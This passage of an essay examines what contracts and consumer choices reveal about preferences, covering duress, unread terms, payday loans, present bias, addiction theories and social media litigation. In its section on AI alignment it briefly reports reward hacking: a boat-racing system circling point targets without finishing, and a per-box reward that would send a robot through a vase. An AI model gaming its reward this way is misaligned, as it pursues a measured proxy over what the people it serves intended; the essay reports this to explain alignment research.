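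The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had attacked this kind of distinction decades earlier, in "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" (1923). A man with no property has to eat, but nearly all food belongs to somebody. If he tries to take it, the police will stop him by force, so he has to earn money from someone who has some. The threat of force under property law therefore pressures him to work, even if his employer makes no threat. Hale thought workers put pressure on employers too, by threatening to withhold their labour, and he did not consider all such pressure wrong. He wanted to show that wages depend on how badly each side can hurt the other by refusing to deal, and that this depends on laws that a legislature could change.

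Wertheimer's approach makes more sense for a court than Hale's. If need alone counted as duress, a hungry man could cancel any purchase of bread. Judges need to know whether the other party did something wrong, and Hale's argument does not help them decide that.

Deciding whether someone who makes a threat is to blame doesn't help an observer learn what the threatened person wants. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a small travel agent whose business depended on selling one airline's tickets. The airline lawfully gave notice to end their contract, and offered a new one only if the agent gave up its claims for unpaid commission. The agent signed. The court accepted that even a lawful threat can occasionally amount to duress, but it upheld the agreement, partly because the airline honestly believed that it owed nothing. An observer could infer from the signature that the agent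 preferred losing the commission to losing the business, whether or not the airline's belief was honest.

Bagchi argues that promises made from need are less voluntary than others because they reveal less about the particular person who makes them. She agrees that they are binding, since denying poor people the power to make promises would only restrict them further. She also notes that need alone never amounts to duress in court, because judges count only threats by the other party that violate the victim's existing entitlements. She describes three farmers who each promise to help with a neighbour's harvest. One has no other way to get help with his own, another hates to see crops go to waste, and the third enjoys hard work and wants to be a good neighbour. Only the first acts from material need, and his promise reveals little about his values. Duty can have a similar effect. Because I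 already have a duty not to steal your car, promising not to steal it reveals less about me than promising to give you mine.

Bagchi's measure works better for personal values than for wants in general. A starving man who buys bread gives excellent evidence that he wants to eat, even though almost everyone would do the same. She allows that choices within a constraint can also be revealing. The starving man has to buy food from someone, but he can still choose between rye and white bread.

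### Choices made in ignorance

Suppose a shopper pays £50 to insure her new washing machine against breakdown. If she weighs risks in the simplest way, her purchase shows that

$$p \times L \ge 50,$$

where $p$ is how likely she thinks a breakdown is and $L$ is how bad it would be for her, in pounds. She may think that half of all machines break down and that a breakdown would be a £100 nuisance. She may instead think that only one in twenty does, but that a week without clean sheets for her bedridden father would be as bad as losing £1,000. The first shopper has a gloomy belief and a mild desire, the second a realistic belief and a strong desire, and both buy the insurance.

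An observer who knows that one machine in twenty breaks down, and assumes that the buyer knows it too, will conclude that avoiding a breakdown is worth at least £1,000 to her. But if the salesman told her that half of them break down, her purchase shows only that avoiding one is worth at least £100 to her. The observer's figure is ten times too high because he has mistaken her false belief for a strong desire.

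Further choices can help to separate what she believes from what she wants. If she would pay at most £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if the machine breaks down, she presumably thinks the chances of a breakdown are about even, and the observer can then work out $L$. This assumes that £10 is worth the same to her whether or not the machine works. If a breakdown would leave her short of cash, she might value the prize more then, and the most she would pay for the ticket would again depend on both her beliefs and her wants.

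People may also be wrong about which options they have. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) analyse an AI adviser that may misread a menu of options before recommending one. For example, someone might ask for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and get one from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas at first assume only that adding items to a menu never removes any item from the adviser's reading of it. They prove that recommendations without a certain kind of cycle fit at least one stable preference, but usually they fit several. In an example with three options, the recommendations determine the order of two, but the third could come first, second or last.

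Observers can recover the whole ranking if they also assume the converse, that whenever one menu as misread is contained in another as misread, the first real menu is contained in the second. Kops and Tsakas say their results apply to any adviser with a distorted view, and the mathematics is the same for someone who misreads a menu and chooses for herself. But the converse assumption is implausible for ordinary contracts, because it requires that two different options never look identical to the chooser. Two loans that differ only in a clause she hasn't read look identical to her.

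People usually agree to clauses they haven't read. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. So few readers are probably not enough to protect everyone else. Some economists had hoped that a careful minority would do so, because sellers who cannot tell who reads the terms have a reason to offer decent ones to all.

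For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a social network that did not exist. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by using a quick sign-up option, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken about half an hour to read. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken at least fifteen minutes to read. Those terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three per cent of the students agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed that clause and another about sharing their data with employers and the National Security Agency.

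Students joining a free website for a study had little to lose, and people may read a mortgage more carefully. But in a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 per cent of American adults also said that they frequently click "agree" without reading the privacy policy. Skipping the terms is often sensible, since few people have time to read them and the company will not negotiate. Bagchi notes that lawyers widely regard waivers in consumer contracts as unavoidable. The click is therefore evidence that the person wanted the software, and perhaps that she trusted the company or the courts to keep the terms tolerable, but it is almost no evidence of whether she wanted any particular term.

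### A loan of £300

A care worker's car breaks down, and she borrows £300 for thirty days from an online lender to repair it. The lender charges 0.8 per cent a day, the most that British rules have allowed since 2015, so she will owe £372. The compounded annual rate is about 1,270 per cent. She ticks a box, types her name and has the money within an hour.

She may have known the price and thought it worth paying. Without the car she would lose £500 in wages, and she would rather pay £72 than ask her sister, who would have lent her the money. Her choice then shows how much she dislikes owing her sister a favour. Or she may have known the price but had nowhere else to borrow, because her bank had turned her down and her sister was broke. Her choice then shows only that she would rather lose £72 than £500, as nearly anyone would. Or she may have thought 0.8 per cent was the whole charge and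 expected to repay £302.40. In that case her choice shows that she would pay £2.40 to borrow £300, but not whether she would pay £72.

| Further evidence | Informed need | No alternative | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks her what she will owe | She says £372 | She says £372 | She says about £302 |
| The website shows her "£372" in large figures before she signs | She signs | She signs | She probably stops |
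| Her sister offers her the money free of charge | She declines | She accepts | She may decline, because £2.40 seems trivial |

The first two tests identify a misunderstanding but cannot distinguish need from a lack of alternatives. The sister's offer can distinguish them, but only once the observer knows that the borrower understands the price. If she saw the real figure during a cooling-off period and still kept the loan, that would be a little further evidence against a misunderstanding. The three explanations can also overlap. She may be both desperate and confused, or she may know the figure but be wrong about whether she can repay it on time.

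Research on American payday loans, which are similar, suggests that borrowers differ in this way. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, had a lender show some customers how the fees add up in dollars as a loan runs on. Those customers took out 11 per cent fewer loans over the next four months. Some had evidently not had the full cost in mind, though most of the borrowing continued. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked borrowers in Indiana how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. On average they said about 70 per cent, and about 74 per cent of them borrowed again. The underestimate came from inexperienced borrowers. Simple ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for a regular customer's borrowing, but a better one for someone's first loan.

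Under the six doctrines, the lender would probably win in all three versions of the care worker's case. It threatened nobody and stated the price correctly, and if she misread the price, the mistake was hers alone. A value learner with only the signed agreement could not tell the versions apart either, though the best way to help her differs in each. If she made an informed choice, it should leave her alone; if she had no alternative, it should look for a cheaper lender; and if she misunderstood the price, it should explain the price to her.

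### Contracts and law as guides for AI

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Both are attempts to specify in advance what an agent will gain from every action in every situation. This is practically impossible, because people cannot foresee every situation or measure everything they care about. For instance, a garage that pays its mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to invent faults. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

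Human contracts have gaps too, and still work. A worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase that appears in her path, even if the contract doesn't mention it. She knows that her employer, her neighbours and if necessary a court would hold her responsible for breaking it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A robot rewarded in the same way would go straight through the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They do not want engineers to write a fixed list of norms into the machine, because the right action changes if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, or if the vase is sacred to the patients who need them.

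This proposal avoids much of the trouble with signatures, because the robot does not have to infer what anyone wants from what they signed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that a community's norms cannot be reduced to individual preferences. But norms depend partly on who can punish whom. In a town where one family owns all the houses, tenants may learn not to complain, and a robot that predicts disapproval accurately will learn this too. Unread terms are another problem, because companies often use the small print to exclude obligations that a court would otherwise imply. The café owner's form did this, so a system that applied implied terms only where the written ones did not address the issue would have decided for the sellers.

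Wealth also distorts the evidence that contracts give about what people value, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge when they discuss markets. Under ideal conditions, voluntary trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. But that outcome gives little weight to people who started with little. Suppose a pensioner offers £5 for enough fuel to heat her bedroom, and a rich collector offers £50 for the same fuel to heat his orchids. The collector gets it. An observer who treats the offers as measures of desire will conclude that heating the orchids matters ten times as much as heating the bedroom.

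Nay wants AI systems to learn from law itself. He argues that surveys, crowdsourced moral judgments and the opinions of AI developers have no authority over people who disagree with them, and that philosophers have never agreed on a theory precise enough to build into an AI system. But democratic legislatures settle disagreements by a procedure that most citizens accept, and courts apply the results to real disputes and publish their reasons. Nay built a system that turns court opinions into training examples. In an example from a case about a bank's retirement plan for its employees, the system labels the bank's decision to add six of its own expensive, poorly performing funds as "negative" from the court's perspective, and its appointment of committee members as "unsure".

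Nay concedes that law partly reflects political power, but considers it the most legitimate available source of a society's values. Court opinions also give a skewed sample of people's troubles. A care worker who has lost £72 will not sue, so cases like hers rarely become training data. Private contracts pose a greater difficulty. Nay notes that they are the one kind of legal text that is not widely available. If engineers did obtain millions of consumer agreements, a system trained on them would mostly learn what companies want from their customers, because companies wrote the terms and hardly any customers read them. He also notes that doctrines such as mistake could help a system understand the background to existing contracts, but judges apply these doctrines only in the few cases that reach them.

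His better answer is fiduciary duty, the obligation of trustees, investment advisers and company directors to put someone else's interests before their own. Contract law generally treats the parties as equals who look after themselves, whereas fiduciary law requires loyalty and care from a party who has more power or knowledge than the other. An assistant built to this standard could not steer the care worker towards an expensive loan in return for a commission, and it would have to mention her sister. This answers much of the objection from pressure and ignorance. But a fiduciary still has to know what is good for the client, and for that Nay relies on existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which start from people's choices.

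In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) claim less for the law. They criticise training that merely satisfies individual users' revealed preferences, and they prefer rules made by accountable institutions. Yet they describe compliance with law as a "lower bound" that other methods should supplement. This seems right for the loan, since a law-abiding sales assistant would not lie about the price but could still sell the loan to a woman who had misread it.

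*Skim the Manual*, a chapter of a book published by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, takes a different approach. It imagines a world of people and machines whose minds differ so much that nobody can compare their gains and losses. Anything that acts as though it makes choices still has revealed preferences, and the chapter says these "may be all we have" when designing systems for such a world. It therefore proposes voluntary cooperation as a standard that everyone could share. If Alice and Bob may each refuse, they will only make moves that at least one of them prefers and neither opposes, which economists call Pareto improvements.

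Relying on voluntary interaction has the advantage that no designer has to decide what is good for strangers. It also makes conflict less likely. If Alice may impose a plan on Bob whenever she gains more than he loses, Bob has a reason to attack first. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), a summary of an updated edition of the book, presents voluntary interaction as a rule of thumb rather than a guarantee. People tend to consent only to what they expect to benefit them.

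The rule of thumb depends on that expectation being accurate, but the care worker who thought she would owe £302.40 also expected to benefit. Foresight Institute recommends better tools for cooperation, such as an escrow account that releases Bob's ten shekels only when Alice has delivered his gourd. Escrow protects Bob if Alice doesn't deliver, but not if he has misunderstood what he is buying.

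Hale's objection also applies, because a Pareto improvement is measured against the parties' existing situation. If Alice owns the only well and Bob is dying of thirst, he will gladly sign over his farm for a bucket of water, and both will prefer the deal to no deal. The Foresight paper argues that a right to cooperate means little without a right to refuse. Bob has that right, but he would die of thirst if he used it.

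Designers might have only choices to go on with truly alien minds, but they usually have more evidence about human customers. A company that can record a click can also record how long the loan terms were on the screen and which other loans the page offered, and it can ask the customer what she thinks she will owe.

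## Impetuosity and addiction

Impetuosity means choosing under a passing impulse or emotion, against what one wants before and after. A man can know exactly what he is buying, face no threats, and still buy something on Monday that he decided against on Sunday and will regret on Tuesday. None of the six contract defences covers impetuosity, so a sober man who signs for a £6,000 hot tub because he was caught up in the salesman's enthusiasm is bound by the contract.

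### Plans that people abandon

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best plan he can will stick to it if everything turns out as he expected. Often he won't, which Strotz attributed to how people weigh future pleasures. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. He may also care about it more as the day gets closer. If so, his ranking of September's options can change between March and September even though he has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency.

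A person can care less about the future and still choose consistently over time. Suppose a woman gives each year 90 per cent of the weight of the year before it. In 1956 she gives 1957 a weight of 0.9 and 1958 a weight of 0.81, a ratio of ten to nine. When 1957 arrives, the weights are 1 and 0.9. The ratio is the same, so she has no reason to change how she divides her money between the two years. Strotz proved that only discounting at a constant rate guarantees this consistency. He suspected that most people start life with a different pattern, in which the weight falls steeply just after the present and then levels off. Someone with that pattern may resolve to give up smoking after the weekend, then change their mind when the weekend is over.

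His evidence was mostly anecdotal. He noted that the US Army offered volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, and that car dealers advertised instalment plans with nothing to pay for two months. He also claimed that poorer Americans overheated their homes whenever they could afford a bucket of coal, which he put down to bad planning. The work he cited attributes the overheating to anxiety over low and irregular pay. A family that has been cold all week may also have consistent reasons for lighting a large fire on Friday.

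### The smoker's numbers

The usual model of present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever happens now, adds one number to constant-rate discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to study saving across generations, and David Laibson applied it to individuals in the 1990s. The value of a plan to someone deciding today is

$$V = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^t u_t,$$

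where $u_0$ is how good today will be, $u_t$ is how good the day $t$ days from now will be, and $\delta$ is the ordinary discount for each day of delay. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything that does not happen today. If $\beta$ is 1, the person is consistent.

Suppose the smoker has a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 1. Smoking on Monday gives him 6 units of pleasure that day and 10 units of harm on Tuesday.

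| When he decides | Weight of the pleasure | Weight of the harm | Value of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −2 |
| Monday | 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | +1 |

The harm looks the same to him on both days, but the pleasure counts twice as much on Monday because he can have it immediately.

Suppose an observer knows that the pleasure is worth 6 and assumes that the smoker has no bias. She infers that the harm is below 6 because he smokes on Monday, and above 6 because he paid on Sunday to avoid smoking. No figure fits both choices, so she has to ignore one of them or decide that he changed his mind. If she knew that his $\beta$ was 0.5, she would infer from Monday's choice only that half the harm is less than 6, and she could correctly put the harm between 6 and 12. If she had to estimate the bias as well, her task would be much harder, because a $\beta$ of 0.9 with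 a harm of 6.5 fits both choices, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.1 with a harm of 50.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie had arrived at a similar idea from experiments on pigeons. In his 1974 study, a pigeon could peck a red key for a little food immediately or hold back for three seconds and get twice as much. The pigeons nearly always pecked. But a few of them learned to peck a different key beforehand, which stopped the red one from lighting up. Ainslie proposed that the value of a reward $A$ after a delay $D$ follows a hyperbola,

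$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. With $k$ at 1 per day, the smoker values Monday's cigarette at 6 − 10/2 = +1 on Monday and at 6/2 − 10/3, or about −0.33, on Sunday. He reverses himself as before, but the change is gradual. Half a day ahead, the pleasure and the harm are each worth exactly 4 to him, so if he smokes at noon on Monday he stopped wanting to abstain around midnight. In the present-bias model he changes his mind all at once, when the cigarette becomes part of "now", and whoever uses the model has to decide whether "now" lasts a minute or a day. An observer who questions the smoker at breakfast may need to know which account is right.

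### Experiments on preference reversal

Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein (1995) offered people real choices between a smaller reward and a larger, later one. They varied the delay before both rewards while keeping the time between them fixed. When the delays got shorter, 34 of the 36 people switched from the larger reward to the smaller one, as Ainslie's curve predicts.

Later researchers doubted what experiments with money measure. A student who receives $20 today does not have to enjoy it today, and if she has savings she may hardly care whether it arrives this week or next. She may also take the earlier payment because she doesn't trust the experimenter to send the later one. To avoid both problems, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, used tedious work, which is unpleasant at the moment people do it. Over several weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed blurry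 Greek letters and played fragments of Tetris. They divided the tasks between two dates a week apart, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, they gave themselves about 9 per cent less work for that day than they had planned. The estimated $\beta$ was about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money, so the choices about money showed very little bias.

These experiments may understate the bias. Experimenters often collect many choices from each person and carry out one at random, so any single choice will probably have no consequences. Reddinger (2025, unpublished) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. He reports far more present bias when the consequence was certain as well as immediate. People also seem bad at predicting their own bias. Ned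 Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2019) estimated a $\beta$ of about 0.83 for unpleasant work, but their participants predicted their later choices almost as if they had no bias.

Even 0.83 is a much weaker bias than the smoker's 0.5. If his $\beta$ were 0.9, smoking on Monday would be worth 6 − 9 = −3, and he would not buy the cigarettes. He would reverse himself only if the harm were between 6 and about 6.7, in which case he was nearly indifferent to begin with. Present bias of the size found among students can explain why people put off typing or take a second biscuit, but it cannot easily explain why a man keeps doing something he believes is killing him, unless smokers are far more biased than students or another cause is also involved.

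### Waiting periods and cooling-off periods

Strotz thought that time inconsistency left economists with no clear idea of what it means to respect a consumer's wishes, because the person at each date is in effect a different individual. But he argued that people are good judges of how to divide things between future dates, so others can trust their choices as long as none of the dates is close. The choices to worry about are those that trade pleasure now for harm later.

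A compulsory waiting period turns an impulsive choice into one about the future. Some American states make people wait a few days between buying a handgun and taking it home. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) compared states as they introduced and dropped such laws, and estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 per cent. They found a smaller and less certain fall in gun suicides. A comparison between states cannot rule out every other cause. Still, the laws only delay the purchase, and some people who wanted a gun evidently no longer wanted it a few days later.

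A cooling-off period works the other way round, because the buyer gets the goods at once and must act to undo the sale. The European Union gives consumers fourteen days to cancel most online and doorstep purchases, and a US federal rule gives them three business days to cancel many sales made at home. Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed American businesses that must offer this right, and most reported that buyers hardly ever use it.

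Perhaps most buyers are content. But present bias can also keep people from using the right to cancel that legislators designed to counter it. Suppose the man with the hot tub regrets buying it, and cancelling requires a tedious phone call that takes 5 units of effort. The refund, which he values at 8, arrives the following week. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, calling today is worth −5 + 4 = −1, and calling tomorrow is worth −2.5 + 4 = +1.5, so he decides to call tomorrow. If he doesn't foresee that he will feel the same way then, he will keep putting it off until the fourteen days are over. An observer can therefore learn a good deal if he cancels, but very little if he doesn't, because he may love his hot tub, may not know he has a right to return it, or may still be planning to call.

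### Four accounts of one packet

Smokers fail to carry out their plans far more often than the Berkeley students did. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) reports that in 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day to try to quit. Only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Economists and neuroscientists have explained this in at least four ways, and they disagree about what a purchase reveals.

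The boldest explanation of addiction is that addicts take the later harm into account when they choose to consume. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) models a person's wellbeing at any moment as depending on what he consumes now and on a stock of past consumption, $S$, which grows when he smokes and fades when he doesn't. With a harmful habit, a larger stock makes him worse off overall but makes the next cigarette more valuable to him, and he considers both effects when deciding whether to smoke. The full price of a packet is what he pays for it plus the value of the health and earnings he will lose later. He buys the packet only if it is worth the full price to him, so his purchase reveals a real preference.

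In this theory, when an addiction is strong, a small difference in the stock can lead one person to abstain and another to use heavily, which may be why few people smoke two cigarettes a week. The theory also explains why people break strong addictions by stopping abruptly, since cutting consumption lowers the stock and so makes the next dose less appealing. Critics object that real addicts are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that addictions often start with an unhappy event, such as a divorce or a death, and that addicts would be even unhappier without the drug. But the theory requires a rational person only to discount the future at a constant rate, however high. Becker and Murphy accept that someone who ignores the future entirely fits their definition, and ask whether he should be called rational.

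The theory cannot easily explain the smoker who pays his neighbour on Sunday. If a consistent planner will not want cigarettes on Monday, he gains nothing by removing them, and if he will want them, he has no wish to remove them. *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) therefore keeps the theory's stock of past consumption but replaces constant discounting with present bias. The smoker in this model looks ahead, but he underestimates how hard it will be to quit and looks for ways to control himself. His choice to smoke on Monday shows what he wants that day, but he may well object to it both beforehand and afterwards. If Becker and Murphy are right, the state should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smokers do to others. Gruber and Köszegi would also tax the harm that smokers do to themselves, and calculate that this raises the best tax by at least a dollar a packet.

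In both of these theories the smoker buys the packet because, at that moment, he prefers it. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, deny this. They start from three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake, past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistakes, and they understand this and try to manage it. In their model a person is usually in a "cold" mode, in which he picks what he most prefers. Cues such as a bar or the smell of smoke can tip him into a "hot" mode, in which he takes the drug regardless of his preferences. He can reduce the risk by staying at home or, at greater cost, by entering a clinic. Bernheim and Rangel compare him to American visitors in London who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Their mistake doesn't show that they want to be hit. Likewise, a packet that the smoker buys in the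 hot mode is not evidence of what he prefers. One that he buys in the cold mode is as good evidence as any other purchase, but the receipt doesn't show which mode he was in.

The neuroscience behind the hot mode concerns dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. In experiments on monkeys, dopamine cells at first fired when the animal received a treat. After some practice, they fired at the cue that came before the treat instead, as if the brain had learned to forecast the treat. Ordinary pleasures keep such forecasts roughly accurate. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, regardless of how pleasant the experience is, so the forecast grows far larger than the enjoyment that follows. On this view, a smoker craves cigarettes because part of his brain greatly overestimates how much he will enjoy them.

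Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, the psychologists whose work Bernheim and Rangel draw on, distinguish "wanting", the pull of a cue, from "liking", the pleasure of the experience. Rats make recognisable faces when they taste something sweet or sour, which gives researchers a measure of liking. Injecting amphetamine into a small region of a rat's brain makes the rat want a reward more but not like it more, and damage to the dopamine system leaves liking intact. In people, drugs that block dopamine do not reduce the pleasure that amphetamine users and smokers report.

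Berridge and Robinson distinguish wanting something from expecting to enjoy it, so on their account a smoker can crave a cigarette that he fully expects not to enjoy. Buying a packet shows that he wanted the cigarette, in their narrow sense, but not whether he liked it or thought it worth having. Much of the evidence for this account comes from rats, whose facial expressions are an indirect measure of pleasure. Research on patients with Parkinson's disease provides some further support. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating in about 17 per cent of patients who took drugs that mimic dopamine, and in about 7 per cent of those who did not.

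| Account | What Monday's packet shows | If the government announces a tax rise for next year | If the shop hides its cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | Smoking is worth its full price to him | He cuts down now | No change, since he learns nothing new |
| Gruber and Köszegi | He prefers it on Monday, though not on Sunday | He cuts down now and may welcome the tax | No change in their model |
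| Bernheim and Rangel | A preference if he was calm, nothing if a cue set him off | He cuts down when he is calm | He makes fewer mistakes |
| Berridge and Robinson | He wanted it, whether or not he likes it | No definite prediction | He craves it less |

### Evidence that separates the accounts

Becker and Murphy proposed a test of whether smokers look ahead. Those who do should smoke less as soon as they expect a higher price, because a weaker habit will cost them less to keep up. Gruber and Köszegi ran a version of this test using monthly data from American states that had passed a tax increase but not yet introduced it. Smokers did react before the tax rose, which is strong evidence against the idea that they never look ahead. But the finding does not favour Becker and Murphy's model over Gruber and Köszegi's, in which smokers also look ahead, or Bernheim and Rangel's, in which addicts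 look ahead when they are in the cold mode.

Evidence about happiness better distinguishes the two theories. A cigarette tax only makes a rational addict worse off, but it may help someone who wishes he smoked less. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) found that when American states and Canadian provinces raised their cigarette taxes, the people most likely to smoke reported being happier than before. Becker and Murphy would predict the opposite. Survey answers about happiness are a rough measure, though, and economists often distrust them.

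The effect of cues is the best evidence for the other two accounts. Recovering addicts relapse more often in the places where they used to take drugs, and clinics often advise them to move house. Some describe taking a drug as a disaster even while taking it. In the best-known case, most American soldiers who became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam gave it up after coming home. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that home had few of the cues that had surrounded their drug use. Becker and Murphy argue instead that the war was a period of extraordinary stress, and that when it ended most of the men no longer had enough reason to continue. The soldiers had left both the stress and the surroundings behind, so their recovery does not show which explanation is right.

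When Bernheim and Rangel ran their cue-triggered model with numbers chosen to resemble cigarettes, consumption hardly responded to price or income, and they call this response "probably unrealistically low". Most of the studies that Becker and Murphy review imply that a 10 per cent rise in price cuts cigarette consumption by 4 or 5 per cent. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that many addicts stop, often without treatment, which the cue-triggered model leaves out. The paper had to add a mechanism to explain this, by which the drug's appeal fades as people age and learn what it does to them.

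### Addicts who respond to incentives

Most smokers are not compelled to smoke in Aristotle's strict sense, although people often say that addicts cannot help themselves. Compulsion in that sense comes from an outside force, such as a gale that carries a sailor off course, which no payment could help him resist. But some smokers quit when they are paid to. When Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered employees of a large American company up to $750 to stop smoking, 14.7 per cent of them had stopped by about a year later, compared with 5 per cent of colleagues who received only information. Incentives also affect users of harder drugs. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 75 per cent of cocaine users who earned vouchers for clean urine samples completed a 24-week treatment programme, compared with 40 per cent of those who did not earn vouchers.

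Even the heaviest users seem to respond to incentives. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, a test of Becker and Murphy's model, found that more addicted smokers responded more to price in the long run than less addicted ones. It also found that younger and less educated smokers paid less attention to the future. Becker and Murphy note that Americans smoked about a third fewer cigarettes per head eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. This response to health information suggests that smoking is not simply a reflex.

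The fact that addicts respond to incentives does not show that their purchases reveal what is good for them. A smoker with a $\beta$ of 0.5 will also respond to money, especially if he is paid promptly, because he then does not discount the payment relative to the cigarette. More than 85 per cent of the employees who could have earned $750 by quitting went on smoking. Some of them may have valued cigarettes at more than that, and others may have wanted the money, tried to quit and failed. The response to incentives shows that an addict's behaviour depends partly on the alternatives, which rules out compulsion in the strict sense but is consistent with all three economic theories.

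For this reason, Bernheim and Rangel warn governments that taxing a drug to protect an addict can leave him worse off. He will buy less of it in his calm moments, but in the hot mode he will buy it anyway and have less left for food and rent. Bernheim and Rangel would rather subsidise treatment and restrict advertising. Which policy is better depends on how many purchases are calm ones, which an observer can partly infer from the circumstances. A carton a smoker orders for delivery next week is better evidence of a considered preference than a single packet he buys on the way out of a pub.

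### Phones and social media

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether phones are addictive in the same sense. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on the participants' phones that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They looked separately for two components of addiction: habit, meaning that use today increases use tomorrow, and a lack of self-control.

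To test for habit, they offered some participants $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. For three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, so part of the original use had been habit. The participants knew about the payments three weeks in advance. By Becker and Murphy's reasoning, they should have started cutting down immediately to make the later reduction easier, but they cut down very little. These phone users took less account of their habits than the smokers who reacted to taxes in advance.

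To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another group set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, and people who always stuck to their plans would have had no use for them, but the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 per cent. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model to all these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. They assumed that what people plan in advance is what they really want. Even on that assumption, the estimate implies that people with full self-control would still spend more than two-thirds as much time on these apps.

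More recent experiments suggest that people may regret using social media for reasons unrelated to addiction. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59. But the average user was willing to pay $28 to have everyone, himself included, give it up. Many of them apparently use TikTok because everyone else does. We can infer from their use that they prefer being on it to being the only one who isn't, but not whether they would rather it existed.

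The average harm to adults also looks modest. A team led by Allcott (2025) paid thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Compared with people who left for only one week, those who gave up Facebook felt better by 0.06 standard deviations and those who gave up Instagram by 0.04. On an IQ scale, 0.06 standard deviations is less than one point. A few people could still suffer badly even if the average harm is small, and these participants were adults.

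The court cases have mainly concerned children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and caused anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn of dangers they knew about (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, CNN). It awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the harm. The companies denied that their platforms could be addictive and pointed to their parental controls. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

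The jury then added $3 million in punitive damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). The newspaper describes the verdict as treating the apps as defective products, whereas Duffy describes findings of negligence, which concern how carefully the companies behaved. In June a judge denied the companies' request for a new trial (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*), and the award survived (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). More than 1,500 similar cases were pending at the time of the verdict, which does not bind the juries that will hear them.

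Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay, recommendations and notifications. Geo News' *US jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* (2026) explains that this made it harder for the companies to avoid liability than a complaint about content would have. Congress has not passed comprehensive legislation, but at least 20 American states passed laws on children and social media in 2025. Some of these laws make users verify their age before opening an account, and a trade association that Meta and Google support is challenging such age checks in court. Like the lawsuit, a 2024 New York law targets design by forbidding platforms to show minors algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent.

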